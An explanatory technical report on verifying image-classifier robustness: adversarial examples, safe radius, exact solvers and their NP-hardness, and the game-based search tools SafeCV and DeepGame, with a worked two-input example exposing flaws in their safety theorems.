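# Verifying neural networks by reinforcement-learning games, compared with exact solvers

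## Adversarial examples, the safe radius and the two ways to search for it

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that pixel changes a person can hardly see are enough to change the output. They altered ordinary photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them all ostriches, and they did something similar with every image they tried. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that networks misclassify these inputs with high confidence, so the scores don't reveal the error. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural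 Networks with Provable Guarantees*, show a road sign that a network classifies as "go right or straight" and, after a slight change, as "go left or straight".

Neural network verification checks whether an adversarial example exists near a given input. One line of work treats the search as a game that a computer plays many times. The computer chooses its moves either with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses sampled plays to decide which moves to explore further, or with a rule it has learned by trial and error. Another line of work uses exact solvers, which work from the network's weights and either prove that a region contains no adversarial example or return one.

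### Distance, margin and safe radius

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but that the network classifies differently. Four measures of closeness are in common use. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a change adds 0.3 to one value and subtracts 0.4 from another.

- The L0 distance counts the changed values: 2.
- The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.7.
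- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5.
- The L∞ distance is the largest single change: 0.4.

A small L0 distance lets an attacker change a few pixels completely, while a small L∞ distance allows changes to every pixel, but only slight ones. Radii under different distance measures are not comparable. For example, shifting all 784 values of a 28-by-28 digit image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L1 distance of 78.4.

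The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. It is positive as long as the network keeps its answer. Verifiers use it because it turns a question about labels into one about numbers. As De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, a verifier looks for the smallest margin anywhere in the permitted region, and if that is positive, the whole region is safe.

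The maximum safe radius is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. The network gives the same answer for every input closer than that. Wu and colleagues compute the radius within a neighbourhood of fixed size d, and if the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example, they record a value just above d. The radius is specific to one input and one network. A large radius for one photograph of a stop sign gives no information about the next photograph, so researchers usually repeat the measurement over many test images.

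### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the ideas already show up in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. Think of it as classifying pictures of two pixels. Class A always scores 0.34. Class B scores

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. If the two classes tie, the output is B.

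The input to protect is (0.4, 0.4). There the first ReLU receives −0.1 and the second receives 0, so B scores 0 and the network answers A with a margin of 0.34. The distance is L∞, so the inputs within distance r form a square around (0.4, 0.4) with sides of length 2r. Ties count as B so that there is a nearest input of class B. If they counted as A, class B would contain inputs ever closer to the boundary but no nearest one.

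### One example refutes, a failed search proves nothing

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a safety claim as a logical formula: for all inputs within distance ε of the original, the network picks the same class. One input within that distance that gets a different class refutes the claim. In the small network, raising x1 from 0.4 to 0.7 gives B a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which beats 0.34. So (0.7, 0.4) is an adversarial example at distance 0.3, and the safe radius is at most 0.3.

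Raising both values by 0.2 instead gives (0.6, 0.6), where class B scores 0.3 and the network still outputs A. This failed attempt establishes the output at only one of the infinitely many points in the square of radius 0.2.

Random testing can miss adversarial examples even after many attempts, because they sit in small pockets of the input space that random sampling rarely hits. Szegedy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each and measured changes to its input images by their root-mean-square size per pixel. Adversarial changes averaging 0.065 made the network misread every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images.

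Proving safety requires an argument that covers every point in the region. In the square of radius 0.05 around (0.4, 0.4), the sum x1 + x2 never exceeds 0.9, so the first ReLU always outputs 0. The difference x1 − x2 never exceeds 0.1, so B scores at most 0.1 and A wins everywhere in the square. The safe radius is therefore greater than 0.05.

These two findings give upper and lower bounds on the safe radius. The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound, here 0.3. A proof that no adversarial example lies nearer than r makes r a lower bound, here 0.05. Finding the adversarial example required only the network's outputs (a black-box method), while the proof used its weights (a white-box method). A search that only finds adversarial examples can lower the upper bound, but it can't establish when that bound equals the safe radius.

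A program that only reports whether a given radius is safe can still be used to measure the safe radius. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that tests one radius, then a larger one if the result is "safe" or a smaller one if it is "unsafe", halving the remaining interval each time.

### Soundness and completeness

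A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe case as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves safety or returns an adversarial example. "Exact solver" is another name for a complete verifier.

Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete, and the small network shows why. If we apply the argument of the last proof to radius 0.15, the first ReLU outputs at most 0.2 and the second at most 0.3, so B scores at most 0.5. Since 0.5 is more than 0.34, the argument doesn't prove that this radius is safe, but it doesn't find an adversarial example either. The first ReLU is largest when x1 and x2 are both high, and the second when x1 is high and x2 is low, so no single input reaches both maxima. An incomplete verifier deliberately takes shortcuts like this for speed, and has to answer "unknown" when they fail.

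On small networks, Weng and colleagues used shortcuts to compute lower bounds within a factor of two or three of the exact safe radius, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017.

The same bracketing works for a whole set of test images. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, point out that the share of images a sound verifier certifies is a lower bound on the share that is truly safe, and the share on which attacks fail is an upper bound. In their example with handwritten digits, one verifier certified 22% of the images and a cascade of two certified 36%, while the upper bound was 48%. Even the cascade therefore left about one image in eight undecided, and an exact solver with unlimited time would resolve all of these.

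### Why exact answers can take so long

An exact solver may need a very long time, because the number of cases it might have to check doubles with each ReLU. Each ReLU is either off, when it outputs 0, or on, when it passes its input along. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. Checking whether some input in the region fits that pattern and gets the wrong answer is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The small network has two ReLUs and so four patterns, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300, or about 10^90.

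Probably no method can avoid going through the patterns in general. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether a region contains an input with a given kind of output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Here the proposed solution is an on/off pattern, which one linear program can check. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

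The translation starts from 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of clauses true when each clause joins three true-or-false variables with "or". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with variables a, b and c, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The clauses can all be true together if the sum of these expressions can equal the number of clauses. This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between, such as 0.5. The original proof, from the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, included a component meant to exclude those values. Sälzer and Lange found that it failed to do so. They replaced it with the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which for any real x equals 0 only at 0 and at 1, and the corrected proof still establishes the theorem.

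Limiting a network's depth or width doesn't make verification easy. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer is enough for hardness. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, observe that checking robustness in an L∞ ball is a question of this kind, since the ball is a box, and prove that it remains NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. Having few inputs does help. According to *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026), exact verification of two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs d, but d appears in the exponent. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that if 3-SAT takes exponential time, one can't do much better in the worst case than list all the regions on which the network is linear. This list can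 grow like n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers of at most n neurons, which is manageable for two inputs but infeasible for 784 pixels.

Approximating the safe radius with a guarantee is also hard. For L1 distance, Weng and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true safe radius, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

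An adversarial example is a short proof that a region is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network once, but no comparably short proof is known in general for a safe region. The rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, are based on this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

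### What the theorem leaves open

NP-completeness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no exact method can verify every network quickly. The networks in the proof are built to encode logic problems, so the proof doesn't show that a network trained to recognise road signs is also hard to verify.

In practice, the difficulty of verifying a network depends largely on how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning on for some inputs in the region and off for others. In a small region, many ReLUs are always on or always off, so a solver need not split them into cases. For example, the first ReLU of the small network is fixed in this way within radius 0.05. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VNN-COMP includes tasks on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million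 parameters. Some allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

Ladner and colleagues also report that α,β-CROWN, the exact solver that won the 2026 competition, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks (4.99%) across six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. On the hardest network, it timed out on 14.33%. These percentages somewhat understate the difficulty because the tasks cover whole test sets, including images that the networks misclassify without any attack, which need no search. Based on the accuracies in the same report, about 36,700 tasks involve images that the networks classify correctly, and the solver timed out on about 8% of those.

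The larger caveat is that these networks came from certified training, which shapes a network so that verifiers can handle it. Adversarial training, which shows the network many attacked images, produces networks that withstand attacks well, but De Palma reports that verifiers fail to certify them in a reasonable time. For such networks, an attack may be the only source of information, and it gives only upper bounds.

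The theorem is about the problem itself, so it applies to game-playing methods as much as to exact solvers. If a tree search returns an answer within a minute on a network where an exact solver runs for days, that is because the search computes only an upper bound on the safe radius.

### The search as a game

The game-based methods use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A state is the current situation, here the picture as altered so far. An action, or move, changes one state into the next, for instance by raising or lowering one input value by a fixed step τ, the grid spacing. A reward is a number that measures how well the play went, and here it should be higher the less the picture had to change before the network's answer flipped. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the current state. It can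 be a simple instruction, such as "always brighten the darkest pixel", or a separate neural network trained to choose actions that earn more reward.

Wu and colleagues set up the search as a two-player turn-based game, in which the players move alternately and both see the whole state, as in chess. Player I picks a feature, a group of pixels such as a patch of sky, and Player II then alters part of it. The game ends when the network's answer changes or the picture has moved further than the permitted distance. Player II always tries to reach an adversarial example by the shortest route.

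Player I can be cooperative or competitive. A cooperative Player I has the same goal as Player II, so the two act as a single searcher that chooses first where to act and then how. Splitting the decision this way leaves fewer options to consider at each stage when there are thousands of pixels to choose from. If both players play perfectly, they find the nearest adversarial example that their moves can reach. A competitive Player I chooses features where changes do the least damage, and the outcome measures how much protection comes from confining an attacker to those features.

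In the small network, let the features be x1 and x2 and let τ be 0.1. Suppose the state starts at (0.4, 0.4), and Player I picks x1 three times and Player II raises it each time. B scores 0.1 at (0.5, 0.4), 0.3 at (0.6, 0.4) and 0.5 at (0.7, 0.4), where the play ends at distance 0.3. If Player I picks x2 every time instead, Player II has to lower it to 0 before B wins, at distance 0.4.

Either play yields an adversarial example, which gives an upper bound on the safe radius, but neither checks the inputs between grid points. Getting a lower bound from such a game also requires a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change from one grid point to the next. An exact solver doesn't use a grid. It splits the whole square into cases according to which ReLUs are on and settles each case in turn.

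## SafeCV (2018): adversarial images found by a two-player game

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) introduced the game-based search in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared at a 2018 conference, and released a program for it called SafeCV. Most attacks at the time followed gradients, which are computed from the network's weights and measure how strongly each pixel influences the scores. SafeCV is a black-box method, so it works without the weights. It chooses which pixels to try first using features of the picture that it can find without the network.

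### Features, moves and rewards

The features come from SIFT, the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform, a computer-vision algorithm that doesn't use a neural network. SIFT blurs the picture by different amounts and marks spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. Each spot, or keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which is higher if the spot persists through many levels of blur. SafeCV centres a bell curve on each keypoint, makes it wider for larger keypoints, and weights it by response strength. This gives every pixel a probability, which is high near strong keypoints and low in blank areas.

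Wicker and colleagues expect a visual system's mistakes to depend on the parts of a picture that carry its structure. They don't assume that a network picks out the same features as SIFT, so the search can change the weights of the SIFT features based on how the network reacts.

A state of the game is an altered picture within distance d of the original. Player I picks a keypoint. Player II then picks some pixels and a sign, and the program adds τ to those pixels or subtracts it. Player I always wants the nearest adversarial example. Player II can be cooperative and share that goal, adversarial and work against it, or random, drawing pixels from the bell curves and choosing the sign by chance. (In the later game by Wu and colleagues, it is Player I who helps or hinders.)

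The paper describes Player II as staying within the chosen feature, but its formal rules allow any pixels, so the keypoint affects only which pixels a random player is likely to draw. Every picture on the grid is therefore reachable by some play.

A play ends when the network outputs the class the attacker wants (in an untargeted search, any wrong class) or when the picture is further than d from the original. The reward is 1 divided by the final distance. In the two-input network from the previous section, with τ = 0.1 and L∞ distance, raising x1 three times ends the play at distance 0.3, for a reward of 3.3. Raising x1 twice and lowering x2 twice leads to (0.6, 0.2), where the network outputs class B with a score of 0.4. The distance is 0.2 and the reward is 5, the highest possible with moves of this size.

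Plays that fail to fool the network also receive a reward. If d is 20 pixels, a play that reaches 21 changed pixels without fooling the network receives 0.048, while an adversarial example with 20 changed pixels receives 0.050. The reward clearly separates adversarial examples near the original image from distant ones, but it barely separates the distant ones from failures.

### Tree search in four steps

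The number of possible plays is enormous. Wicker and colleagues put it at roughly 1000^20, or 10^60, for small pictures and 50,000^100, or about 10^470, for photographs of the size used in the ImageNet competition. SafeCV therefore explores only part of the game, with Monte Carlo tree search. The original picture is the root of a tree, each move leads to a child node, and every node stores how many plays have passed through it and how much reward they earned in total. The search repeats four steps:

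1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the search moves from node to child until it reaches a node whose moves are not in the tree yet.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the possible next moves from that node to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From each new node, it plays at random until the play ends. Player I draws keypoints in proportion to their response strength, and Player II draws pixels from the bell curves.
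4. **Backpropagation.** It adds the reward to every node on the path back to the root and raises each of their visit counts by one.

The selection step uses the upper-confidence rule, which gives each child j the value

r̄_j + √(2 ln n / n_j).

Here r̄_j is the average reward of the plays through that child, n_j is the number of those plays, and n is the number of plays through its parent. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose 20 plays have passed through a node, 15 through its first child with an average reward of 0.20, and 5 through its second child with an average of 0.10. The values are 0.20 + 0.63 = 0.83 and 0.10 + 1.09 = 1.19, so the next play goes through the second child, despite its lower average.

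The exploration bonus is large compared with SafeCV's rewards. An adversarial example with four changed pixels earns 0.25, while a child with 100 of its parent's 200 visits has a bonus of 0.33. The paper's convergence plots cover at most 50 simulations. If the program uses the rewards unscaled, a search that short spreads its visits almost evenly, and the SIFT weights probably have the most influence on the search.

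After a set time the search commits to the move at the root with the highest average reward and makes the resulting picture the new root. (The paper gives limits of 20 seconds for the whole procedure and 60 seconds for each move, but also a total of one minute per picture, so the first two figures are probably swapped.) Committing keeps the tree small, but it can discard the best answer, because the move with the highest average over its random plays may not be the one that begins the best single play. And if the search commits to changing a pixel that the nearest adversarial example leaves unchanged, a later move has to restore that pixel to reach the example. In the experiments this is often impossible, because the moves set pixel values to 0 or 1 instead of shifting them by τ, so a grey pixel can't be restored once it has been changed.

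### One searcher with two-part moves

Wicker and colleagues made Player II cooperative in all their experiments, so the two players act as a single searcher. One player choosing the best pair of keypoint and change would get the same result as two players choosing the best keypoint and then the best change for it.

Splitting the move still helps the search. There are 1,568 ways to set one pixel of a 28-by-28 image to 0 or 1, and a short search can't try each often enough to estimate its value. Keypoints let the search collect results for a whole area of the image.

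The two players would compete if Player II were adversarial, but the SafeCV paper reports measurements only for a cooperative Player II. It defines an interval from the distance reached with a cooperative Player II to the distance reached with an adversarial one, with the distance for a random Player II somewhere between.

SafeCV is reinforcement learning in a limited sense. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) study within the framework of reinforcement learning in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. It has the usual states, actions and rewards, and its estimates of how good each action is improve as the program plays. But those estimates apply only to the search tree for one picture, and SafeCV trains no policy, so each new picture needs a full search. Attacks that train a reusable policy came later.

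### What convergence means here

Wicker and colleagues state that the tree search converges to the best strategy once it has fully explored the game tree. This is true of any finite game, but it has no practical consequence here because the game has 10^60 plays. A more useful guarantee would cover a partly explored tree and show that the estimates approach the true values as the number of plays grows. Users of the upper-confidence rule usually cite Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) for that guarantee, as the SafeCV paper does.

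Shah and colleagues found the 2006 proof incomplete. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines whose odds never change. In a tree, the rewards from each move change as the search below it improves. SafeCV uses a logarithmic bonus, which suits fixed odds. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a version in which the bonus grows as a power of the number of visits, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also relies on polynomial bonuses.

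In practice, SafeCV stops when its best adversarial example hasn't improved for a fixed number of iterations, such as 10 (ε = 0.1) or 20 (ε = 0.05). This stopping rule is called 1/ε-convergence. The search can stall in this way at the nearest adversarial example or far from it.

For very small changes, there are other ways to tell whether an even smaller change would work. The SafeCV paper shows two handwritten digits that the network misreads after two pixel changes, found in fewer than 50 iterations, and reports confirming that two is the minimum. Ruling out every change of a single pixel to 0 or 1 takes only 1,568 runs of the network. An adversarial example with one changed pixel needs no check, since no smaller L0 distance is possible.

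SafeCV gives no such assurance for larger images. On VGG-16, the published examples needed between 113 and 287 pixel changes. One changed the network's label from great white shark to tiger shark, and another changed it from crutch to bakery. The plots level off within about 20 simulations, but a much closer adversarial example may still exist.

### Digits and small photographs

The main experiment used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 grey pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels). The networks had about 600,000 and 1.25 million parameters. Wicker and colleagues ran SafeCV on 1,000 random pictures from each collection, for up to a minute per picture, and averaged the L0 distance of the adversarial examples it found.

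They compared the averages with results from two white-box attacks. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) uses gradients to rank pixels by influence and changes the most influential first. The other attack, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), uses gradient descent to reduce both the size of the change and a penalty that applies until the network outputs the attacker's chosen class. Wu and colleagues later reran all three attacks on the same networks.

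| Attack | MNIST, first comparison | CIFAR-10, first comparison | MNIST, rerun | CIFAR-10, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 9 | 27.96 | 9.19 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| JSMA | 17 to 20 | 20 to 25 | 33.86 | 19.61 |

In the first comparison, SafeCV beat JSMA and lost to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Beating a gradient-based attack is a good result for a program that doesn't use the network's weights. But only SafeCV was run for this comparison. The other figures came from Carlini and Wagner, who had used different networks. Their figures are also for the easiest case, in which the attacker tries every wrong class and keeps the nearest result. In that case, a picture that the network already gets wrong counts as a change of zero. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so about a fifth of its pictures counted as zero, and the average for the rest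 would be above 7.

The figures also use different units. Carlini and Wagner counted changed pixels, while the SafeCV and JSMA figures are for changed values. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Wicker and colleagues note in a footnote that 5.8 changed pixels could mean anything from 5.8 to 17.4 changed values. SafeCV's 9 lies inside that range, so the first comparison doesn't show which attack did better on CIFAR-10. MNIST images are grey, with one value per pixel, so the two counts are the same there.

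The rerun removed most of these differences. Wu and colleagues, the SafeCV team plus two others, tested all the attacks on the same two networks and measured each by the number of pixels it changed. They left out pictures that the network got wrong and allowed ten minutes per picture. SafeCV changed about four times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. Its MNIST average was twice the one first published, which came from a different network and different settings, so a SafeCV figure from one network is a poor guide to its results on another.

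SafeCV also lost its apparent advantage in speed. According to the 2018 paper, JSMA takes several minutes per picture and the Carlini-Wagner attack is ten times slower. In the rerun, JSMA took about 3 seconds on MNIST and less than 1 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 17 seconds on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, while SafeCV took 12 and 26.

All these averages are upper bounds on the safe radius. The lower Carlini-Wagner averages show that SafeCV's adversarial examples were often much farther from the original image than the nearest one, but not how near that one is.

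### The traffic-light network

Finding a fault requires only an upper bound, and SafeCV's most striking result is a fault found in a traffic-light network. Nexar, a company that collects dashboard-camera footage, had published over 18,000 pictures for a contest to classify traffic lights as red, green or absent. Wicker and colleagues tested a winning entry, a small network with three convolutional layers and an accuracy of about 90%. Each picture has 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 values.

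On average, changing 4.85 values was enough to change the network's answer. Since a move sets all three values of a pixel, this is probably fewer than two pixels per picture. The search took 0.3 seconds per picture, or about five minutes for 1,000 pictures. Changing one pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence, and it classified another altered red light as green with 95% confidence.

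SafeCV then searched specifically for changes that produce "green". Excluding the pictures that the network already classified as green left 500, and SafeCV succeeded on all of them, with an average of 3.23 changed values and 0.21 seconds. Oddly, forcing this one answer took fewer changes than forcing any wrong answer, probably because the first average included the green pictures. To account for the difference, those must have needed about 6.5 changes or more on average, assuming the untargeted search did no worse than the targeted one on the other 500. So this network was probably easier to push towards "green" than away from it, and a false "green" is the more dangerous error for a car.

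This experiment shows that a network with 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures can still fail after a one-pixel change. It doesn't show that a car would run a red light because, as the authors point out, a real controller would also use other sensors.

Lu and three colleagues had argued in 2017 that adversarial examples are no great worry for self-driving cars, because the examples stop working when the camera moves. To test this, Wicker and colleagues photographed traffic lights in Oxford, altered a picture until the object detector YOLO got it wrong, printed it and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO still detected ovens, microwaves and television screens. This disproves the claim that such examples never survive a change of view, but one printed example can't show how common such errors are. Wicker and colleagues credit the result to SIFT, whose keypoints stay the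 same when a picture is rotated or resized. Stable keypoints don't imply that the network's error will survive as well.

### A safety condition that no grid can meet

Wicker and colleagues also wanted a failed search to count as proof of safety. Their theorem uses two numbers. The first is a Lipschitz constant ħ: if two inputs are L1 distance x apart, the network's confidence in a class differs by less than ħx between them. The second, ℓ, is a confidence gap. Take any two inputs that the network classifies differently, and measure how much its confidence in the first input's class drops from one to the other. ℓ is the smallest such drop over all pairs. The theorem states that if

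τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ

and the best possible play on the grid ends further away than d, there is no adversarial example within distance d.

Two inputs with different classes differ in confidence by at least ℓ, so they are more than ℓ/ħ apart. If every input in the region lies within τ/2 of a grid point, and τ/2 is at most ℓ/ħ, then every input has the same class as its nearest grid point. So if the region contains an adversarial example, it also contains an adversarial grid point, which a perfect search would find.

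However, ℓ is zero unless the network gives every input the same class, so no positive τ satisfies the condition. If two inputs have different classes, the point halfway between them must differ in class from at least one of them, which gives a pair with different classes at half the distance. Repeating this step produces such pairs arbitrarily close together. But the theorem's own argument requires every such pair to be more than ℓ/ħ apart, which is possible only if ℓ is zero.

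The two-input network shows how quickly the condition becomes unusable. Softmax, a standard formula, converts the network's scores to confidences that add up to 1. At (0.6195, 0.4), class B scores 0.339 and the network classifies the input as A with a confidence of 0.50025. At (0.6205, 0.4), class B scores 0.341 and the confidence in A is 0.49975. So ℓ is at most 0.0005. Since ħ is about 0.5 for this network, τ can be at most 0.002. Closer pairs of points lower this limit further.

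Real pictures have only 256 levels for each value, so they form a finite set, and the smallest gap over that set can be positive. But changing one value by one level at a time can turn any picture into any other, and the class must change somewhere along the way. Two pictures that are only 1/255 apart then have different classes, so τ has to be below 2/255. The only step that fits both this limit and the 256 levels is 1/255, and that grid contains every possible picture in the region, so applying the theorem means checking them all.

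Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test pictures. The estimate is positive, but the smallest gap among these pictures overestimates the true one, because pictures in a data set are usually far apart and seldom lie on the boundary between classes. The resulting τ is too large, so the method can classify an unsafe region as safe.

This happens even in the two-input network. Suppose the data set consists of (0.4, 0.4), which the network classifies as A with a confidence of 0.584, and (0.9, 0.1), where its confidence in A is 0.364. The estimated gap is 0.22, which allows any τ up to 0.88. With τ = 0.5, the only grid point within L1 distance 0.35 of (0.4, 0.4) is the original input, so the search finds no adversarial example and the theorem implies that the region is safe. But (0.7, 0.4) is an adversarial example at distance 0.3. More data would shrink the estimate,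 but no finite sample brings it to zero.

The paper also suggests computing ℓ with a method that guarantees its result. Such a method would return zero or a negative lower bound, so the theorem would again allow no grid.

The second error is the claim that every input lies within τ/2 of a grid point, for which the proof gives no derivation. For L1 distance, the claim holds only if the input has a single value. With two values, the centre of a grid square is τ/2 from each corner in both directions, a total of τ. With the 784 values of an MNIST picture, the distance can reach 392τ. Even a network with a positive ℓ would therefore need a grid 784 times finer than the theorem requires.

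Neither error affects the adversarial examples that SafeCV found, because the network's output confirms each one. The experiments did not rely on the theorem, because their moves set pixels to 0 or 1 and no search in the paper ended with a finding of safety. Wicker and colleagues write in their conclusion that they had not yet found a safe network. Wu and colleagues' later grid theorem corrects the covering distance and replaces ℓ with the margin at each grid point, which can be positive.

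## DeepGame (2020): what a grid of test points can prove

Wu and colleagues replaced SafeCV's theorem with a new one and wrote a second program, DeepGame, based on it. Their paper appeared online in 2018 and in the journal *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020.

The new theorem limits how far the nearest adversarial grid point can lie beyond the nearest adversarial example. Unlike SafeCV's premise, its premise can be true, but apart from rare coincidences only in regions that contain no adversarial example. A weaker claim still holds and gives lower bounds for networks with few inputs. The objection to the premise, the weaker claim and all the calculations on the two-input network are original to this report.

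### Two distances

The two players cooperate to find the safe radius, searching within a distance d of the original input. The formal definitions specify which wrong class the players aim for, but the theory is much the same if any wrong class counts.

Wu and colleagues define a different quantity, feature robustness, for a competitive Player I. The features divide the picture into non-overlapping groups of pixels. The result of a play is the total length of Player II's changes, which Player II tries to minimize and Player I tries to maximize.

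Under this definition, Player II can change the chosen feature by any amount in one move, so Player II can go straight to the nearest adversarial example within that feature. Player I therefore does best to choose the feature whose nearest adversarial example is furthest away. This makes feature robustness the safe radius of the most resistant single feature.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat, counting changed pixels. Two changes are enough to fool the network if they can be anywhere in the picture. It takes three within the sky alone or the cat alone, four within the trees, and five within the grass. The safe radius is therefore 2, and the feature robustness is 5, the fewest changes that let an attacker succeed within any one of the features, whichever it is. Feature robustness cannot be smaller than the safe radius, because an adversarial example confined to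 one feature also counts toward the safe radius.

### From infinitely many inputs to a grid

A region around a picture contains infinitely many inputs. Wu and colleagues reduce them to a finite grid of inputs that the players can reach from the original picture in steps of τ. The theorem bounds how much the distance to the nearest adversarial grid point exceeds the safe radius.

Each grid point is the centre of a cell, which contains every input within half a grid width w of that point. The width depends on the distance measure and on the number of inputs n:

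- for L∞ distance, w = τ
- for L2 distance, w = √n · τ
- for L1 distance, w = nτ

For an MNIST image, which has 784 values, these widths are τ, 28τ and 784τ. L0 distance has no such width. It counts even the slightest change to a pixel as 1, so a smaller τ doesn't make the cells smaller.

The cells have to cover the whole region. Wu and colleagues use only the grid points inside the region, which can leave a gap at its edge. For example, with d = 0.19, τ = 0.05 and L∞ distance, the outermost grid points are at 0.15 and their cells end at 0.175. Adding the grid points just outside the region closes the gap.

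Next comes the Lipschitz constant. Suppose that the score of the centre's class can change by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and the score of a rival class by at most L₂. In the worst case, the first falls while the second rises. Moving from the centre of a cell to its edge then reduces the margin by at most (L₁ + L₂) · w/2. If the margin at the centre is at least that large, no input in the cell has a higher score for the rival class. Wu and colleagues require this at every grid point in the region, for the rival with the largest constant:

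w ≤ 2 · margin / (L₁ + L₂).

If the premise is true, the centre of the cell containing the nearest adversarial example has the same class as that example, so the centre is adversarial too. It is at most w/2 further from the original picture. The distance to the nearest adversarial grid point therefore overestimates the safe radius by at most half a cell width.

### The two-input network breaks the limit

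In the two-input network, class A always scores 0.34 and class B scores ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The original input is (0.4, 0.4), the distance is L∞, and a tie counts as B.

The true safe radius is 0.17. Within distance r of the original, B's score is at most 2r, which occurs when x1 rises by r and x2 falls by r. B therefore first ties with A at (0.57, 0.23), where x1 − x2 is 0.34 and the first ReLU is off.

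A's score is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If only one ReLU is on, x1 and x2 each change B's score at a rate of 1, for a total of 2. If both are on, the score is 2·x1 − 0.9, so the rate is also 2. B's Lipschitz constant is therefore 2, and since w = τ, the premise requires a margin of at least τ at every grid point.

Let τ be 0.05. At distance 0.15, B scores at most 0.30 and the network still outputs A. At distance 0.20, B scores 0.40 at (0.6, 0.2) and the network outputs B. The nearest adversarial grid point is therefore at distance 0.20. This exceeds the true radius by 0.03, which is more than half a cell (0.025).

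A lower bound derived from the theorem can be wrong. In this example, subtracting half a cell from 0.20 gives 0.175, which would mean that every input nearer than 0.175 is safe, but (0.57, 0.23) is an adversarial example at distance 0.17.

The theorem's premise fails here, so this example does not disprove the theorem. The grid point (0.55, 0.25) has a margin of 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.04, less than the required 0.05. The network classifies that point as A, yet its cell contains (0.57, 0.23). Of the 81 grid points within distance 0.20, 11 fail the condition. B scores either 0.30 or 0.35 at each of the 11, so they lie close to the boundary between the classes.

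In this network, the nearest adversarial grid point is always at 0.17 rounded up to the next multiple of τ, so the error can approach a whole cell. The error can be larger in other networks, because a small pocket of class B can lie undetected between grid points, and the next adversarial grid point may be many cells away.

### A finer grid has the same problem

In the two-input network, the premise is false for every τ up to 0.1, however small. Starting at (0.4, 0.4), we can alternately raise x1 by τ and lower x2 by τ. The first ReLU stays off, so each move raises B's score by exactly τ. At some move the score reaches or passes 0.34. The margins just before and just after that move add up to τ, so one of them is at most τ/2, but the premise requires τ. A smaller τ lowers the requirement, but it also puts grid points closer to the boundary, where the margin is smaller.

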